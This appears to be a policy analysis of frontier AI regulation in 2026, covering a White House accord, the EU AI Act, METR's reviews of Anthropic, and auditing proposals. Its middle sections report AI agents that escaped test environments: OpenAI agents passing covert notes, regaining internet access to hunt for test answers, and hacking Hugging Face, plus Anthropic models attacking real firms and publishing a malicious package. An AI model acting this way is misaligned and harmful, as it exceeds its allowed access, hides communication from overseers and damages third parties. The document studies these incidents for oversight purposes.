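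If this is licensing, it lacks the usual protections. A drug company that fails to get approval receives reasons and can appeal. Because the government says it grants no permission, a developer has no refusal to challenge, and Trump's order creates no rights enforceable in court. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would be a large improvement and would make the White House's claim that companies decide for themselves easier to believe.

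Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president restricts one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in, release its own. The worry is reasonable, because the administration was in court with Anthropic over a separate dispute while deciding what to do about Anthropic's models.

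Voluntary review is also weak from the government's side because it depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington, and a reckless developer could decline to take part. Officials would then have to rely on something like export controls, which may not legally apply to ordinary customers of an online model. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to authorize this, with disclosure and court review.

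### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The same day Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so the title does not mean that the accord covers only future, more powerful systems.

The signatories promised four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes at length:

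1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It has controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and others to stop its models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

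The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biology, chemistry and models that hack without instructions. The hacking provision was an obvious response to the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer. The accord also includes an outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a working control, and the results go to its own board. None of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see those results.

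Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but did not sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

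Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, argued on 30 November that such duties should be compulsory. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that he welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause training.

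## The European Union's AI Act and the AI agents that left their test environments

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in all 27 member states. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand a developer's documents, test a model itself and have it taken off the European market. California and New York did not give their own agencies these powers. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The first big case under the Act may therefore concern models that were not for sale, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them.

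### Duties for the most capable models

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the developer that offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, which partly addresses the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger.

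The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence.

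A "serious incident" under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum like California's $1 billion in damage, but it may not cover a break-in at a software company that loses some private data and recovers within days.

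The AI Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

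### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in a few lines. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out steps for meeting them. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the full text to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The signatory must consider four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with capability thresholds it has set itself, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has promised not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Before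 release, it sends the AI Office a report on these steps.

The company still judges its own model, as it does in California, and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release it. But the AI Office receives a detailed safety case for each model, so it can challenge a weak safety case without waiting for a whistleblower.

The code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could weaken the rule considerably if companies make little effort to find them. Under the code, a company that uses this exception should allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

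Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code names cybersecurity breaches explicitly, which partly makes up for the vagueness of the Act's definition.

### How companies tried to shape the code

Independent experts wrote the code over about nine months, publishing three drafts. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups working on safety. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment, but the developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Consulting the developers separately made sense because they know how their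 tests work and would have to follow the code, but that reason applies much less to deciding which risks the code should cover.

Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. Campaigners objected. Under the final text, companies should consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is still not on the compulsory list. The final text kept outside evaluation and the requirements on cyberattack, weapons and loss of control.

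In early July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission made some concessions but refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models. Meta then declined to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow down AI in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

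### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer and to evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

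Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The Act's text contradicts the first claim. He added that a ban might achieve little if the model stayed available on the internet, which is more plausible, at least for open-weight models.

The power to demand access has already become useful. In May the Commission still depended on companies to give access voluntarily. OpenAI offered access to a new model, but Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP. A Commission spokesperson responded that it would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according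 to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Staffing is a weaker point. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety earlier in the year, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The office also has help from a scientific panel of 60 members, including Bengio and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the panel's members can together ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

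### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to May, when OpenAI was training several research models in sealed environments. The agents could not reach the internet or each other, but they could install software through an internal server. They began leaving notes for one another on that server and then found a way to make it fetch pages from the internet.

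An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. When the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' notes, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages and regained access to the internet.

In the test that led to the break-in, each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for the answers online and suspected that Hugging Face had them. They collected login details that users had accidentally made public and combined these with previously unknown flaws to take control of some of the platform's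 servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

Most of the agents already had the right answer by then. They had read the test's published code and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were taking over one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and published its first statement on 21 July. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies' security teams made contact.

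OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test so it could measure the models' full capabilities. A research model that it never meant to release was mainly responsible for the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on 9 July, played a smaller part by repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data into a public file.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

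OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for models that had reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

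In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's login details. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two victims Anthropic had been able to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

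Anthropic first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models believed they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment, it later withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. Mythos 5 had ignored many signs that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs, it still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it carried on in most of the replays.

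A fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It was in test runs that the original search had missed. A much wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

This safety claim changed within months. Anthropic deserves credit for the search and for correcting itself in public. But its first account was more comfortable for the company, and a regulator that relied on it would have concluded that the main remedy was better network settings.

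The UK AI Security Institute has had the same problem as developers, according to a report carried by Euronext. It ran one fictional hacking exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by an agent based on Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From talks to planned proceedings

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests also covered how companies train their models, so they were not simply a reaction to the hacks.

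Another case soon emerged inside the EU, where OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that incident reports "are not just a tick-box". He did not say when OpenAI had sent its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the code's deadlines.

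On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. In her speech, quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she said the Office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

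Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted it as saying that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the Act. Proceedings could anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

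Taralej's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reports Virkkunen's view that developers' claims about dangerous capabilities can be a form of marketing, and that a system whose own maker calls it very dangerous should not go on the market. This is a good answer to a company that wants the publicity without the consequences, but it would be a mistake as a general rule because it would punish developers for being candid. Under the Act, the test is whether the risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

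### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators do not seem to have considered that a model might escape its test environment.

The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face falls outside the Act on the narrow reading. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, meaning supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI never offered the model to anyone, and the break-in did not supply it to anyone either. The exception for real-world testing does little to bring the model under the Act, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep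 its test inside. Four members of the European Parliament share this reading and regret it, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. One of them, Brando Benifei, was among the main architects of the Act.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. People familiar with the planned proceedings gave Bloomberg a third argument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

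The Act offers some support for this. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. Under its preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. OpenAI's agents took private data, which may mean that people's rights were affected. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

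The two readings matter more for some models than others.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Was it a product? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Led the attack on Hugging Face | No, and never meant to be |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated one attack and copied private data | Yes, on general release from 9 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its target | Yes, though the test may have come first |
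| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package | Yes, for vetted partners from 9 June; the test may have come first |
| Anthropic's research model | Broke into one company's application | No |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not in that version |

The Commission's strongest case probably concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a model is on the market, its developer has to keep assessing and reducing its risks, and further testing no longer counts as testing "prior to" release. OpenAI could reply that the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one it sold, but this argument is weak because the underlying model was the same. It could also reply that Sol did not lead the attack, but that bears more on how serious any breach was than on whether there was one.

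The Commission might also avoid the exemption by relying on the Act's requirement that developers protect released models and the infrastructure they run on. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a research cluster, so the Commission could ask whether the same weaknesses exposed the weights of models already on sale. It also has the power to check OpenAI's statement that the events did not affect customer data or its products.

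The case against the research models is much weaker. The Act ties its duties to a developer's decision to supply a model, and it has no rule that treats an escape as such a decision, though it would make sense as policy for a law to apply once an agent attacks outsiders. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing each incident case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and the Parliament to amend the Act if the exemption is that broad. He is right to ask, because a company cannot sensibly plan its tests around a duty that begins only when a test goes wrong.

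### When the danger comes before release

A rule triggered by release does not cover harm that a model does before customers have it. This gap did not matter for GPT-2 in 2019, because a program that only writes text cannot hurt anyone while it stays in the laboratory. But agents that can find unknown flaws and work for days can do harm during testing. They also face fewer restrictions in the laboratory than after release, because testers switch the safeguards off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents.

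Pre-release rules encourage this kind of test. The Act requires developers to attack their own models to find weaknesses, and a serious test of hacking ability needs a capable model, a realistic target and few refusals. That is a reason to regulate test conditions rather than to test less. Outside evaluators need the same rules, since all of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that a contractor had built, and the British institute also had an accident.

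A rule that takes effect when a model is released may never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. Companies increasingly use such models to write code and do research, with access to valuable internal systems. California asks large developers for confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further since the incidents. Regulating the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would also cover these models, because the company's duties would not depend on what it decides to sell.

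A research exemption is reasonable because a university group that trains a small model should not need a compliance department before it runs an experiment, and premature rules could push useful safety research elsewhere. The exemption also says that research must still obey the rest of EU law, including data protection. But laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to establish when a company's software attacks somebody by accident. Compensation is no easier to get. The EU abandoned a proposed law on AI liability, a decision that Benifei and his colleagues regret.

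A narrow change would be enough. The EU could keep the exemption for ordinary research but require developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them, and report any escape within days, whether or not they plan to release the model. This would add little work for the largest developers, because they have begun doing much of it themselves. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and monitoring its agents' reasoning more closely. Anthropic now requires its partners to meet security standards before running an unreleased model without safeguards.

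## METR's reviews of Anthropic: checking a developer's claims from inside

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic that drew on data the company keeps secret. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that the company's August risk report had understated this speedup. METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas the European Commission can demand such data by law.

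### How the reviews began

Anthropic's safety framework calls for a risk report every three to six months. As Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company said only that it would "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, and it can change the framework at any time.

In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It warned that its methods would not be reliable against a developer that tried to game the review.

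METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

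### October: low risk, mainly because the models were limited

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the 186-page report. METR published its review of the report's chapter on this risk on 20 October, after seeing the public text and some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low.

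METR's best guess was that Anthropic's estimate was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This makes the reassurance temporary. A model that can't keep up a long deception without getting caught is fairly safe whatever its aims. Its successor may be able to, and then the public depends on alignment and monitoring, the two parts of the argument that METR found weaker. Anthropic's estimate described its models as of mid-July, when the most capable was an unreleased one called Model 2. By the end of October the company had finished training Models 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

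METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement is therefore only modest evidence that these models were safe, because it might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There were other signs of this. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. (A similar exercise at OpenAI, by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, also found new ones.) Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case from the August report in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

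### November: twice the old rate of progress

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether AI was already speeding up the research that produces better AI. If so, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than regulators or Anthropic had planned for.

METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

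The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two. Taking everything together, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

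Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the company had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and no other change of pace, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

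### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reports. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 80% is very uncertain, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

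In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. They estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering. Individual productivity also differs from the speed of a whole company. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that take as long as before, the whole project goes less than twice as fast.

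METR had already had trouble with the obvious alternative, a randomised trial. In a February update on its study of software developers, METR (2026) reported that more of them were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so a trial without them underestimates the benefit. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also could not reliably record how long each task took.

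METR's estimate could be too high or too low, for reasons that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

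METR saw no major obstacle to further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times during the project. Its researchers also disagreed about the speed-up. Most project members came to accept the doubling even though, as Mowshowitz notes, the team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes the estimate more credible, since they had no earlier prediction of rapid progress to defend.

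### What the August report had left out

METR's other review of 5 November examined the chapter on automated research that Anthropic wrote in August. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the chapter, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and AI made research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of this work. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

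METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

If AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in October, the company's August statement that the figure was below two could still be true. But readers would have learned little from it about how much the overall pace of progress had risen, which matters more for predicting when the next danger will arrive.

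METR's work also mattered for Anthropic's own framework, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, though she was not describing her own investigation. Five days after the reviews, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work probably made it harder for the company to wait, although Anthropic was already planning to publish its own analysis.

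### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its reasons, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), were that its internal capability index had risen steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

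The steady index is reasonable evidence, but the 88% figure is not. Anthropic's employees also told METR that AI was mainly assisting them, so a company can apparently double its pace while people still steer most of the work. The explanation for Argon is harder to assess because the public has only DeepMind's account of its compute, whereas METR had Anthropic's figures and could rule out faster growth in compute there.

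Then, in an interview published on 29 November, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or the October statement may have been too cautious. An outside reviewer with METR's access could probably have determined which was true.

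### What someone must see to check a claim

The evidence needed depends on the claim. The table sets out five kinds, with a case of each.

| Claim | What someone must see | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous capability | One success under recorded conditions that others can repeat | Claude Mythos Preview took over a British test network |
| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Repeated failures by the strongest version, without safeguards and with expert elicitation | GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the institute's hardest network |
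| Safeguards hold | Attacks by skilled testers, and logs showing where and when the safeguards were running | Anthropic overlooked a classifier gap for eleven months |
| A company follows its own policy | Every version of the policy, dated records of tests and decisions, and interviews with staff | OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Several years of scores, including unreleased models, with data on compute, staff and AI use | METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled |

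Testers can check the first claim with access to the model alone, but they need information from inside the company to check the others. A tester could attack a classifier for weeks without learning whether it was running everywhere the previous winter. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons when it discovered its eleven-month gap.

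An auditor also needs old versions of a developer's policy, because someone who has only the current one can miss a dropped commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, by the time it had a model at the third. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without publishing those tests. The company said that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. Its main list of changes did not mention this, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

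### Why absence is the hardest to show

A failed test may only reflect weak elicitation, and even with good elicitation, a few failures can't rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

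These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. A bigger budget, better tools or further training could raise the rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so developers have to rely on proxies. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

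Evaluators partly get around this by testing for simpler skills that the dangerous one depends on. A model that loses track of a two-hour task is unlikely to carry out a secret plan lasting months. METR's October conclusion drew on limits of this kind. But once a model improves enough to pass all the simpler tests, its scores no longer give testers any reason to think it lacks the dangerous skill. Anthropic had roughly reached this point with its research tests by August, which is why it lost confidence in its own assessment.

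### Audits with graded levels of assurance

In January 2026, 48 researchers proposed turning occasional reviews into a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and check its practices against relevant standards. They think published documents alone are not enough for this, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

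The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures rather than merely confirm the company's. Because models and safeguards change so often, each finding would come with conditions and lapse once those conditions no longer held. If METR's October review had worked this way, its conclusion might have lapsed when Anthropic finished training a much more capable model.

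Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. The researchers call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. The second level requires more internal access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of its risks, and the researchers want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and the researchers want developers and governments to fund the work needed to make such audits possible.

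METR's November assessment had nearly the access that the second level calls for, but it was narrower, since it dealt with one question at one company. It was far from the fourth level because Anthropic supplied the data and decided what was too sensitive to share. METR had no evident way to make sure that nothing important was missing. That does not suggest Anthropic deceived anyone, and the findings were hardly flattering to the company. But a regulator who wants to rely on such reviews has to consider how they would work at a less willing company.

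The levels are a good idea, mainly because they would stop a company from using the same word, "audited", for a week of testing and a three-month investigation. The bigger difficulty is finding people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and setting up a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Several of them work for organisations, including METR, that would carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. The contributors also include Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating companies rather than models, and Yoshua Bengio, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

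### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

METR has long-standing connections with the people it evaluates. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objected in September when Anthropic turned to METR to investigate its four hacking incidents instead of hiring a rival firm. It pointed out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cited ties between METR's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has had many supporters at Anthropic.

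The article offers no example of METR softening a finding, and its talk of "globalist" loyalties doesn't support its case. But shared assumptions can bias even an honest evaluator. People who have worried about the same dangers for years may overlook others, or trust a company too much because it shares their concerns. They may also exaggerate the dangers they worry about, which would make METR's estimate of the speed-up too high rather than too low.

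METR's rules deal mainly with money. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. It has also become less dependent on any single donor or customer. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and has a contract to advise the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it large amounts of free model use, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

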